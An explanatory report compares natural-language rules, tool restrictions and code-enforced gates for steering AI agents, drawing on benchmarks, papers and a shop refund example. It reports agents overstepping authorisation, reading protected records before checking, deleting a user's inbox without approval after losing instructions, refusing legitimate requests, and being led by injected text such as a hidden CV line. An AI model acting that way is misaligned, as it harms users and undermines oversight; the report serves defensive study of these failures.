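# Three ways to steer AI agents: natural-language rules, tool restriction and enforced workflows

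## How an AI agent acts and where it can be constrained

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, picking an action, reading the result and picking again until the task is complete. A chatbot that misreads its instructions gives a bad answer, but an agent that does so can email the wrong person or pay out money. In practice, developers constrain agents mainly in three ways. They put rules written in ordinary language in the model's input, limit which tools and resources the agent can use, or write code that fixes the order of the steps and refuses departures from it.

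The running example is a shop's customer-service agent with tools to look up customers and orders, issue refunds, send email and query the shop's database. The shop's policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity first, refund only orders that arrived late, get a manager's approval for any refund above $100, and stay polite. This is an ordinary use of an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, lists customer support as one of two especially promising uses of agents and mentions refunds as an action that software can carry out for them.

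### The loop

A language model produces text and cannot itself refund anybody. The harness does that. This is the ordinary software around the model, which builds the model's input, runs the actions the model asks for and can refuse them. The descriptions of the loop in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* and by Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which covers OpenAI's coding agent, agree on the essentials. For a customer who wants money back for a late parcel, it runs like this:

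1. The harness assembles a text from the shop's standing instructions, a description of each tool, the conversation so far and the customer's latest message.
2. The model reads this text and produces either a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request that the harness run a function. Here it asks for the order record.
3. The harness runs the function, or refuses to.
4. The harness adds the result, or the refusal, to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model answers without a tool call.

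Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can read at one time. Bolin points out that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls on a single request and fill this window. The harness then replaces the long history with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in this step, and advises developers to keep lasting rules in a rule file, whose contents the harness supplies again with every request.

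Refusing an action does not end the run either. The model receives the rejection as text and, according to Anthropic, typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Blocking an action therefore prevents only that action, and the model still determines what the agent does next.

An agent's execution path is the sequence of steps it has taken so far in one run. Two runs on the same refund request can take different paths. In one, the agent looks up the customer to check their identity, then looks up the order and issues the refund. In the other, it looks up the order and issues the refund without checking the customer's identity. Both runs use tools the shop chose to give the agent, and both may refund the right amount to the right customer, so only the path shows that the second run skipped the identity check.

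### Three places to intervene

A natural-language rule is added when the harness assembles the text for the model. The developer includes a sentence such as "verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund", and the model reads it along with the rest of the text.

A tool restriction limits an agent's tools and the access behind them. The harness can leave the refund tool out of the list it offers, refuse every call to it, or run under an account that has no authority to move money. Security engineers call the guiding idea least privilege. These measures count as restrictions because the limit is outside the model and stays the same whatever the agent did earlier.

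An enforced workflow uses code to control what happens between the model proposing an action and the action being executed, based on the steps taken so far. It usually does this with a gate, which is a check in code that blocks an action until set conditions are met. For example, a gate can block a refund until the record shows a successful identity check. The code can also run the identity check itself before the model makes any decision. Anthropic uses "workflow" only for systems in which predefined code directs the model, and "agent" for systems in which the model directs itself. Here, "enforced workflow" covers both fully scripted procedures and agents that direct themselves but have gates at a few dangerous points.

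If h is the path so far and a is a possible next action, the model gives that action a probability p(a | h). Adding a rule r to the model's input changes this probability to p(a | h, r). As an invented example, an agent might refund an unverified customer in 20% of cases without the rule and in 1% with it. That is a big improvement, but in the remaining 1% of cases nothing stops the refund from going through.

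A restriction fixes a set A of actions that can run, without changing the model's probabilities. If refunds are not in A, the chance that one goes through is zero after every path, however high a probability the model gives it. This also blocks refunds for verified customers whose parcels were late. A can allow only some uses of a tool, such as refunds up to $100. But it cannot allow refunds above $100 only once a manager has agreed, because A does not depend on what has already happened.

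In a workflow, the set of permitted actions, A(h), depends on h. It excludes refunds until h contains an identity check, then includes them. Programmers often write this set as a state machine, which lists stages and the actions permitted at each one. When A(h) contains only one action, the code in effect dictates the step.

On this account, a tool restriction is a workflow whose permitted set never changes. A natural-language rule changes how likely the model is to choose each action, but not which actions are permitted. The shop can use all three together, in which case the model proposes actions according to p(a | h, r) and the harness filters them by A(h). The filter does not control which permitted action the model chooses, so if A(h) includes both a curt email and a kind one, whether the customer gets a polite email depends on the model.

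### The general version

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) broadens this idea by defining a policy as a function of four inputs: which agent is acting, its path so far, the action it proposes, and a record shared by all of an organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. The general case is a run-time check that uses all four inputs. Access control (permissions and lists of allowed tools) is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns 0 if the type is on the list and 1 if it is not. Prompts fall outside the definition because they make better paths more likely without evaluating any action.

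The motivating example from Kaptein and colleagues also applies to the shop. Reading a database and sending an email are each harmless, but reading confidential records and then emailing an outsider may be a leak. An agent with permission for both could leak data this way, and a list of allowed tools does not distinguish the harmful sequence from a harmless one. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping a few running facts, such as whether an approval has occurred and how sensitive the data seen so far is, and updating them after each step, so that the check doesn't have to reread the whole path.

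Kaptein and Khan list an affiliation with Kyvvu, a company that develops such a policy engine, and the paper's reference implementation is Kyvvu's. The paper reports no experimental results. Some of its claims don't need any, since it follows from the definitions that a fixed list of tools cannot express "only after an identity check". But how often prompts fail in practice and whether run-time checks are worth the overhead are empirical questions, and the paper offers no data on them. Kyvvu's engine scores how serious a concern is, but nobody has yet calibrated these scores against actual violations, so they can't yet be treated as probabilities. The guarantee also assumes that every action passes through the check, and Kaptein and Khan concede that an agent able to write and run its own code may break that assumption.

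Others also make this basic division. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) separates requirements that a model interprets probabilistically from specifications enforced independently of the agent. *SARC* (2026) likewise treats prompts and static access control as insufficient, but it starts from the constraint instead of the path and examines where in the loop a developer can enforce each kind of constraint.

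### When someone else writes part of the input

The difference between changing the odds of an action and changing the set of possible actions is greatest under prompt injection, where someone writes text to pass for an instruction and places it in material the agent reads. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve it. The model may comply. SQL injection, an older attack on databases, can be prevented because a database can keep instructions and data apart. A language model has no such separation and predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so David C thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection.

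A customer's message might claim that a manager has already approved a $400 refund. That claim enters the same context window as the shop's own rule, and both affect the probabilities of what the model writes next. A gate that checks the harness's records for an approval will find none and block the refund. David C therefore advises developers to rely more on deterministic safeguards outside the model than on keeping malicious text away from it. These safeguards limit the damage but don't eliminate it, because an injected instruction can still trigger any permitted action, and an agent with broad access may have many.

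### Why a good success rate is not enough

If natural-language rules only make an agent more likely to behave as intended, a developer needs to know how reliably it does so over many runs. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of this, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent gets a task right in all of k repeated attempts, averaged over tasks. The benchmark simulates retail and airline service desks with written policies, and it combines tool restriction with natural-language rules. The software rejects a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but the baggage allowances exist only as text that the agent has to apply.

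Say the shop's agent handles a given request correctly 90% of the time. If the attempts are independent, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, as the single-run success rate to the power k. For eight attempts that is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so the agent will probably fail at least once, even if it looks dependable in a demonstration.

Real scores fall less steeply, because tasks differ in difficulty and an agent tends to fail the same ones again. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business workflows, such as refunds. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single runs and got 47.5% of the tasks right all 20 times. If the tasks were equally hard, the formula would have predicted about 0.03%. The open-weight model Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of single runs but got only 17.6% of the tasks right all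 20 times, so two models with similar averages can differ greatly in consistency. On the 20 tasks of *Incident-Arena* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 59% on one run to 41% on three and 33% on five. With so few tasks, the 95% interval for the single-run score is wide, from 43% to 74%.

Scores have risen since 2024, when Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved about 61% of their retail tasks. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 81% on the current English retail tasks. It also reports that about a tenth of the airline and retail tasks were invalid, and that a scoring flaw had raised one small model's airline score from 29% to 93% by leaving out runs in which the model repeatedly returned nothing usable.

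None of this measures how often agents break rules. An agent can fail a task without breaking any rule, and Li and colleagues attribute most failures to agents not recovering from tool errors, unmet preconditions or unsuccessful lookups. Yao and colleagues also note that their grading would pass an agent that broke a rule by processing a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires, as long as the final database was correct.

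### Where the categories blur

Some constraints are hard to assign to just one of the three techniques. If the refund tool accepts only order numbers that an earlier lookup returned, the constraint is a workflow by the definitions above, even though it resembles a limit on arguments, because which arguments the tool accepts depends on the path. A tool that blocks a second refund of the same order is harder to classify. Its code checks the order's status in the database and does not check the path, but the agent's own earlier refund changed that status. The late-orders clause can be a plain restriction, since the delivery date stays the same whatever the agent has done.

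Enforced limits can also come with written instructions. A tool's description gives an agent both access to the tool and instructions for using it, and Anthropic recommends taking as much care over tool definitions as over prompts. Its developers found that a coding agent made mistakes with relative file paths after changing directory, so they changed the tool to require absolute paths, and the errors stopped. OpenAI's coding agent runs shell commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, and the harness also gives the model a written description of those limits. According to Bolin, the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, and tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

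A gate can also help the model correct a mistake. In Strands Agents' *Lesson 7*, a tutorial for a toolkit for building agents, a gate much like the shop's blocks a refund until the agent has looked up the customer and the order history, and sends back the reason so that the model can do the missing step. For rules that are hard to write as ordinary code, such as not overpromising delivery times, the tutorial uses a language model to check compliance. This check is placed where a gate would be, but its result is again probabilistic.

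Training and monitoring can also help control an agent, though they fall outside the three techniques. Training changes the model, for instance so that it gives instructions priority over anything in the data that resembles one. Most developers who deploy an agent have little control over training, but more of them can monitor what the agent does. David C recommends logging tool calls, partly because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may reveal the attack. But as Kaptein and colleagues point out, a monitor that reads the logs afterwards can only detect a problem. In the refund example, the shop would already have paid the money.

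## How natural-language rules reach and shape an agent

A natural-language rule can affect an agent only while its text is in the model's input. For the shop, that text could be as short as this:

> You answer customers of an online shop. Refunds compensate people whose parcels came late. Fraudsters often pose as customers to get refunds.
>
> - Verify the customer's identity before you discuss an order or issue a refund.
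> - Refund only orders that arrived after the promised date.
> - Do not refund more than $100 until the approvals system shows a manager's approval. A customer's word that a manager agreed is not an approval.
> - Be polite. When you refuse, give the reason and tell the customer what they can do next.
> - If a case does not fit these rules, do not issue a refund. Pass it to a colleague with a short summary.

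This example rule set is only about 110 words, so it fits anywhere. Real rule sets are much longer, so it matters where a developer puts each rule. The harness loads some text at the start of every session and other text only when it seems relevant, and compaction doesn't treat all text the same way.

### When the text loads and how long it lasts

The simplest place for a rule is the system prompt, the text that the harness puts ahead of the conversation in every request. Coding agents offer several more places, and *Steering Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, compares them. A rule file named CLAUDE.md in a project's main folder loads when the session starts. A path-scoped rule loads only when the agent works with certain files, so a rule about web-service code stays out of a session spent on documentation. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task.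 The harness loads only the skill's name and description at first, then adds the full text when the user calls for it or the model selects it as a match for the task.

Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a page of the same agent's documentation, describes what compaction does to each kind of text and gives token counts for a sample session (a token is a word or part of one):

| Where the rule is | When it loads | After compaction | Tokens in the sample session |
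|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Session start | Unchanged | 4,200 |
| Rule file in the main folder | Session start | Harness reads it again from disk | 1,800 |
| Path-scoped rule | When the agent touches a matching file | Gone until the agent reads a matching file again | 290 to 380 each |
| Skill | Description at the start, full text on use | Used skills return, up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total | 450 for all descriptions, 620 for one skill in use |

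In that session the harness loaded 7,850 tokens before the user typed anything, about 4% of a 200,000-token window, and the project's rule file took up less than 1%. Many current Claude models accept a million tokens. A rule file therefore rarely takes up space the work needs, and caching lowers the price of sending it repeatedly. The larger problem, according to Anthropic, is that irrelevant lines make the model less likely to follow the lines that matter. It recommends keeping the main file under 200 lines but gives no measurements to support that number.

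Path-scoped rules disappear at compaction because they enter the conversation history along with the file that triggered them. This is often harmless because the rule comes back when the agent next opens a matching file. The loss is riskier when the rule governs something other than editing. For example, a rule stored with the payments code might require warning the security team before anyone changes a password, but the agent could change the password without opening a payments file. Anthropic advises developers to remove the path condition from any rule that has to persist, or to move the rule to the main file.

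When a used skill exceeds its 5,000-token allowance, the harness keeps only the beginning, so a crucial condition in the last paragraph may disappear halfway through a long job. If the agent has used many skills, the harness drops the oldest ones entirely. As of May 2026, the harness also did not reload the list of skill descriptions after compaction, so the model could lose track of skills it had not yet used.

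Anthropic says step-by-step procedures, such as a release checklist, belong in skills, because thirty lines about releasing software are useless in most sessions. The shop could write its refund procedure as a skill: look up the customer, compare the details, check the delivery date, check the amount, get approval if necessary, issue the refund, send the email. This works only if the model recognises that a conversation needs the skill and then follows the steps in order. OpenAI's *Customization*, a page on its coding agent Codex, describes a skill as defining a workflow and naming the tools to use. Under this report's definitions, a skill is still a natural-language rule, because nothing stops the agent from issuing the refund before finishing the checks.

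Some harnesses also let an agent hand a side task to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window. In Claude Code, a subagent normally gets its own copy of the rule file but none of the conversation. Two built-in subagents, one for exploring code and one for planning, don't get the rule file either. An instruction the user typed in the chat reaches a subagent only if the main agent repeats it when handing over the task.

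Codex loads its rule files once per run. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it looks for a file called AGENTS.md in each folder from the project's main folder down to the one where the user started it, and joins the files into one text. The model gives precedence to instructions from folders closer to the starting one because they come later in the text, but no code enforces this. One of OpenAI's sample rules, for a payments folder, forbids changing access keys without telling the security channel. Codex loads that rule automatically if the user starts it in the payments folder, but not if the user starts it in the main folder and the work leads to payments later. Claude Code would load its equivalent when it read a file in that folder.

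Codex also stops adding files once the total reaches 32 KiB, perhaps 8,000 tokens of English. Since it starts from the top, the most specific rules are the most likely to be left out. OpenAI's guide doesn't cover compaction, but it suggests starting the agent and asking it to summarise its current instructions, which is a useful test. Codex also loads skills on demand, while AGENTS.md is always on, according to Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*.

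### How models learn whose instructions count

Because customer messages and tool results can contradict the shop's policy, AI companies train their models to rank the sources of instructions. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed an "instruction hierarchy" that ranks system messages first, user messages second and tool results third.

OpenAI's current ranking of instructions is part of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), root rules, which nobody can override, come first. System messages from OpenAI come next, followed by developer messages, user messages, and guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction grants them some. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update that mainly covered other subjects,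 such as teenage users and false premises, and mention no change to the ranking.

The shop's policy counts as a developer message and the customer's requests as user messages. The customer can therefore ask for a reply in Spanish, which the policy leaves open, but can't waive the manager's approval. If a sentence in an order record reads like an instruction, the agent should not follow it.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, express the ranking as an operation on sets. Let B₀ be all possible responses and Cᵢ the responses that the i-th source's instructions allow, counting from the highest rank down. Then:

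Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Suppose the shop's policy allows only responses that issue no unapproved refund above $100. A customer's request for Spanish narrows this set to the responses in Spanish. No response in the set issues an immediate $400 refund, so the model should disregard a demand for one. If the customer asked for both at once, the formula, read literally, would throw out the request for Spanish too, because it treats all instructions from one source as a single set. The Model Spec avoids this by filtering instructions one at a time.

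The formula describes the behaviour that training aims for. It resembles the permitted set A(h) of an enforced workflow, but no code computes it when the agent runs. To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues wrote tasks that pair a high-ranking instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, with a short program that checks whether a response complies. A second model writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the model in training fail, tries it out and revises it. The model in training then answers the final message several times, the program scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some tasks include harmless requests that only look forbidden, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything.

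This raised the average score of GPT-5-Mini, a small model, from 84.1% to 94.1% over 16 tests. On conflicts between developer and user, the kind that matters most to the shop, the score rose from 83% to 95%, so the model still failed to follow the developer's instruction in about one conflict in twenty. Newer and larger models may well do better. In ordinary conversation, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 71% to 66%. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the specification, partly because no training can cover every situation and partly because a model can learn to give the right answers for unintended reasons.

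*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) also distinguishes between sources: Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products on its models, and end users. But it relies less on fixed rules and consists mostly of factors for the model to weigh, with a few things the model should never do.

### Roles, purposes and reasons

A rule can apply to cases it doesn't mention. The Model Spec directs models to consider the intent behind an instruction, and OpenAI illustrates this with very short developer messages that give the agent a role but don't address the user's specific request. One states only that the agent provides recipes and cooking advice for an app. When a user asks for sports news, the agent should decline and offer help with cooking. Another authorises the agent to offer deals on cars from a catalogue, but the agent should still refuse to sell one for a dollar.

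A role can also include instructions that a developer doesn't notice. Claude Code lets developers replace its default "output style", the part of the system prompt that gives the model the role of a software engineer's assistant. Anthropic warns that this also removes its instructions on how widely to change code, how to treat security concerns and whether to run tests before declaring the work finished, unless the developer chooses to keep them. A developer who only wanted a friendlier tone could end up with an agent that programs less carefully. Appending a sentence to the system prompt instead leaves the default role in place.

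Giving the reason for a rule helps an agent with cases near the rule's edge. The shop's text explains that fraudsters pose as customers. If someone gives a correct order number but writes from an unfamiliar email address, the identity rule doesn't settle whether that is enough, but the reason for it suggests asking for more proof. Anthropic takes this approach further than most developers would. It wants the model to understand its situation so well that it could construct the rules itself. OpenAI sets a limit on such reasoning. A model may suggest how a user could approach a difficult colleague, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative. Both companies' documents describe what they want from a model, and neither is evidence of how much a stated reason improves an agent's compliance.

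The evidence on roles in teams of agents is better. In the main experiment in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, but no program could do both on these data. The safety score was the share of cases caught. A single agent usually scored higher than a team running on the same model, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the experiment, the team scored about 59 percentage points lower. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point.

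Two changes to the instructions helped. One required the manager to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file. The other required the manager to write a safety specification for all the coders before dividing up the work. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that, across the models, appointing the safety lead raised the score by 26 points, the specification by 15 and the two together by 32. Only the combination worked reliably from model to model. Telling every coder that safety was their personal responsibility did not close the gap, nor did having agents review each other's work.

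The reason seems to be diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the assembled program less often and were less likely to fix a harmful result when they found one. These behaviours statistically account for 76% of the safety lead's benefit but only 6% of the document's. The document probably just made the coders more cautious. The coders could already edit files in the shared folder, so the lead gained an assignment but no new access. I find this the most relevant point here, and a purely technical account can't capture it.

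 The wording alone changed what the team did.

The pattern was similar but weaker when teams built a news recommender, where one model still scored 8 points below the single agent even with the combination. On consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ratings of Claude Opus 4.1's teams above those of a single agent. All the models came from one company. The scores reflect which of two incompatible goals a team favoured, so they are good evidence that wording can shift an agent's priorities but much weaker evidence about whether it will obey a firm rule.

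### Prohibitions, directives and the value of a rule file

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, tested whether rule files improve a coding agent's work. They collected 679 rule files from GitHub and extracted 25,532 rules. About 65% were facts about a particular project, and only 3% were safety rules such as "do not modify unrelated files". They then ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 over 5,000 times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, changing only the rule file. A run succeeded if the agent's fix passed the project's tests. To exclude tasks the agent always or never solved, they ran it three times on all 500 and kept the 58 it solved once or twice.

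| Rule file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Curated by the researchers | 63.8% |
| Random files from GitHub | 63.8% |
| Popular files | 60.3% |
| Files for the wrong kind of programming | 58.6% |
| Files for the right kind of programming | 56.9% |
| Popular files with the sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
| Files originally written as CLAUDE.md | 56.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that having a rule file matters far more than what is in it. They suggest that any instructions on roughly the right subject prime the model to work more carefully.

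These results are too weak to show whether the rule files helped at all. The gap between 50.0% and 63.8% is eight tasks, and no single file differed significantly from the baseline (the lowest p-value was 0.077). The argument that they helped depends on all seven beating the baseline, which would have a 0.008 probability of happening by chance if the comparisons were independent. But the comparisons all share the same baseline runs, so an unusually low baseline score would make every file look good, and that may be what happened. In a second experiment on the same 58 tasks, the agent averaged 60.3% over three runs without rules, which equals or beats the scores of five of the seven rule files. On a set of 35 tasks, it scored between 68.6% and 74.3% without rules and 65.7% with 18 curated rules.

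The contrast between prohibitions and directives comes from those 35 tasks, on which Zhang and colleagues removed each of the 18 rules in turn and counted a change of more than 5 percentage points as an effect. The three rules that helped were all prohibitions. They barred the agent from refactoring (restructuring) code outside the issue, adding new dependencies, and touching files unrelated to the fix. The four rules that hurt were all directives, including "follow the existing code style" and "handle edge cases". Zhang and colleagues suggest that directives distract a capable agent because it already knows how to program, while a prohibition matters only when the agent is about to make a mistake.

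It's a plausible idea, but the other 11 rules had no clear effect, and two of those were also prohibitions. The split is significant at the 5-point threshold (p = 0.029) and disappears at 10 points. Only the rule against refactoring had an individually significant effect, and that effect would not remain significant after correcting for the 18 rules tested. Other results in the same paper point the other way. When the agent received ten rules of a single type, rules about tools and process, such as running tests, did better than safety prohibitions, by 63.8% to 60.3%. The rule against new dependencies, used alone, coincided with failures on 4 of 17 tasks that the agent had previously solved. This was among the worst results of any rule, though chance alone would produce about two failures.

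More importantly, the experiment measured task success, not obedience, so a rule would appear to have no effect whether the agent ignored it or followed it without changing the test results. This may also be why the success rate stayed between 59% and 67% as the number of rules rose from 0 to 50, although Anthropic warns that adding instructions to the system prompt makes Claude follow them less strictly. An agent could ignore half of its 50 rules and still fix the bug. The shop, however, needs its agent to obey the identity check, even though the check makes most honest refunds slower and no more correct. Random rules might make the agent more careful, but they would not include the shop's $100 limit.

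A written prohibition is not necessarily secure, despite the preference for guardrails in the title. Anthropic calls an instruction the wrong tool for preventing something that must never happen.

### What only words can do

Suppose a woman writes to the shop about a late parcel ordered by her husband, who has since died. She can't pass an identity check in his name. A gate would rightly block the refund, but it wouldn't stop the agent from asking her three more times for his account details. The rules on politeness and on cases that don't fit would guide the agent to express sympathy, explain the difficulty, and pass the matter to a colleague, even if nobody at the shop had foreseen a bereaved customer.

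OpenAI compares this with constitutional law, in which a written text can't anticipate every case and hard cases need interpretation. It also argues that more intelligent models will still need written guidance, because what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on value judgements that people have to make and debate. Whether a refusal is polite also depends on judgement. A programmer could ban certain words or require an apology, but a cold email can pass both checks. A second model could judge the tone, but it would need its own natural-language rule.

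Natural-language rules are also quick to change. If a delivery strike begins at noon, the shop can add a sentence telling the agent to mention the strike and promise no delivery dates, without retraining a model or releasing new software. Codex rebuilds its instructions every time it starts, so an edited rule applies from the next run. Claude Code keeps its copy of the main rule file until the session ends or compaction makes it read the file again, so a running session may continue with the old rule.

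The same ease lets rule files decay. Anthropic describes shared files where every team adds instructions and nobody deletes any. It recommends giving each file an owner and reviewing changes as carefully as code. For organisation-wide rules, administrators can install a central rule file that individual users can't exclude. This ensures that the model receives the rules but doesn't guarantee that it follows them.

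## How often agents break natural-language rules, and why

How often agents break rules depends on the rule, the task and what counts as a breach. Two benchmarks from 2026 give the best evidence on agents doing office and customer work. AuthorizationBench measures how often an agent does something its user never authorised. DeputyBench distinguishes agents that act before checking whether they are allowed to from agents that check and then decide wrongly.

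### Overstepping when nothing blocks it

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and expanded them into the 286 tasks of AuthorizationBench. Each task has an "authorization contract" that contains the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions that go beyond the instruction. The agent sees only the instruction. In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but not post there from the user's account.

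In the test environment, the agent can always finish the task within bounds, but no access control stops it from overstepping. A simulated user answers if the agent asks a question. After each run, a language model reads the record and judges separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it overstepped. Its judgments on overstepping matched a human annotator's in 97 of 100 runs.

Four models were each tested at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for the open-weight model GLM 5.3. The rate was almost the same (19.1%) in runs where the agents completed the task, so completion did not indicate good behaviour.

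Every task in the benchmark is based on a known failure and includes some pressure to repeat it, so the results don't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use. The tasks also avoid telling the agent where the boundary is, so many of the failures are closer to misjudging an unstated limit than to defying a written one. Agents would probably break a rule as explicit as the shop's $100 limit less often. But the benchmark counts only the actions on its list, so it may have missed other ways that agents overstepped.

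On average, agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%), but two models changed in opposite directions. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The gap remains after adjusting for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, but it is still a correlation. Agents may ask more often on tasks where the limit is easy to notice. In 214 of the 313 overstepping runs where the agent asked the user a question, it first asked after it had already taken a forbidden action. The simulated user was also unusually dependable, because it always replied and refused every proposal to overstep.

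### Acting before checking

The shop's agent could break the identity rule by comparing the customer's details and wrongly accepting them, or by going ahead without comparing anything. *DeputyBench* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) contains 100 tasks that separate these failures. Each task has two versions with the same policy and almost always the same request, but a fact in the company's records makes the request permissible in one and forbidden in the other. For example, an agent has to pay an invoice to a new recipient, and the policy lets it open the recipient's confidential bank details only if a verification has succeeded. To pass, the agent must do the work in the permitted version and commit no violation in either, so an agent that refuses everything scores zero.

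The best of 11 model configurations, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of the time. Across all the models, the forbidden versions produced 1,115 violations:

| What the agent did | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| Read a protected record before checking whether it was allowed to | 78.3% |
| Made a payment, disclosure or other change before checking | 12.4% |
| Saw enough evidence and still decided wrongly | 9.3% |

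Four in five of the premature reads came in the agent's first step. Gemini 4 Neon, which practically tied for first place, requested a protected record before or together with the policy in about 46% of runs. It then refused the forbidden action every time, so scoring only its final actions would have revealed no problem. GPT 6.2 Astra seldom read records too early, but it refused or put off 31.8% of legitimate requests.

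These shares depend on the choice of tasks. In 42 of the 100, reading a record could be a violation, and Zhao and Lin chose tasks partly by trying them on models. They also wrote a second set of 24 tasks and froze it before running any model on it. On the 12 of these tasks that restricted reading, four models passed between 30.6% and 86.1% of the time. Zhao and Lin then added a checklist of about sixty words that named the policy and the conditions to confirm, without revealing whether the conditions held. With the checklist, all four models passed at least 97.2% of the time. The set is small, and only one model's gain over the 24 tasks stays significant after correction for multiple tests, but all four models improved.

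More exact wording can therefore prevent many violations, if the developer knows in advance which checks matter. The shop's rule, for example, requires the agent to verify identity before it *discusses* an order or issues a refund, but doesn't specify whether the agent may look at the order record first.

### Unclear limits

Reviewers can also disagree about where a limit lies. In one AuthorizationBench task, a user asked an AI agent to send the dates of some performances to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The human annotator counted this as overstepping and the AI judge did not, although both had the list of forbidden actions, which an agent given only the instruction would not have.

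People often give vague instructions because they rely on shared habits to supply the missing details. "Sort out this customer's complaint" might or might not include offering a discount. Zhang, Li and colleagues list several related problems, such as an instruction that gives a goal but no stopping point, a phrase with two sensible readings, and an old instruction that still seems to apply. In all of these cases, the agent can go wrong without disregarding the user's words.

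### Rules that disappear from a long session

Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that in February 2026 an email agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, despite an instruction to ask for confirmation first. The agent ran on software called OpenClaw, and the same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox. In a post that Willison, a software developer, reproduced on a blog, Yue wrote that the instruction was to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". According to Yue, the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction in the process.

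This is plausible, but it is Yue's own diagnosis, and a lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she sent it several new messages telling it to stop. Another user suspected standing instructions that told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all of those she could find but might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

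Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, staged a similar situation 100 times with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. The agent had to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not act until the user approved. Before compaction, it never deleted anything. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary kept the constraint in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Repeating the constraint after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can also change how the agent understands the job. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam.

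*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found the same pattern in seven models from different families. With no rule, the agents took the unwanted action in 47% of runs. With the rule in context, they never took it, which shows how well a short, clear rule can work. After compaction, they took it in 30% of runs. The paper examined 81 of the compacted runs more closely and found that the agents broke the rule in none of the 18 where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 where the summary did not.

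Compaction increased violations of company rules far more than violations of general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database, which models tend to follow without being told. Violations of a $100 purchase limit, a company rule much like the shop's refund limit, rose by 43 percentage points. Chen made the summaries very short, which makes them more likely to omit a rule. Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness left intact. The shop's written policy will therefore survive compaction if it is in the system message, but compaction can remove an instruction that a supervisor types partway through the session.

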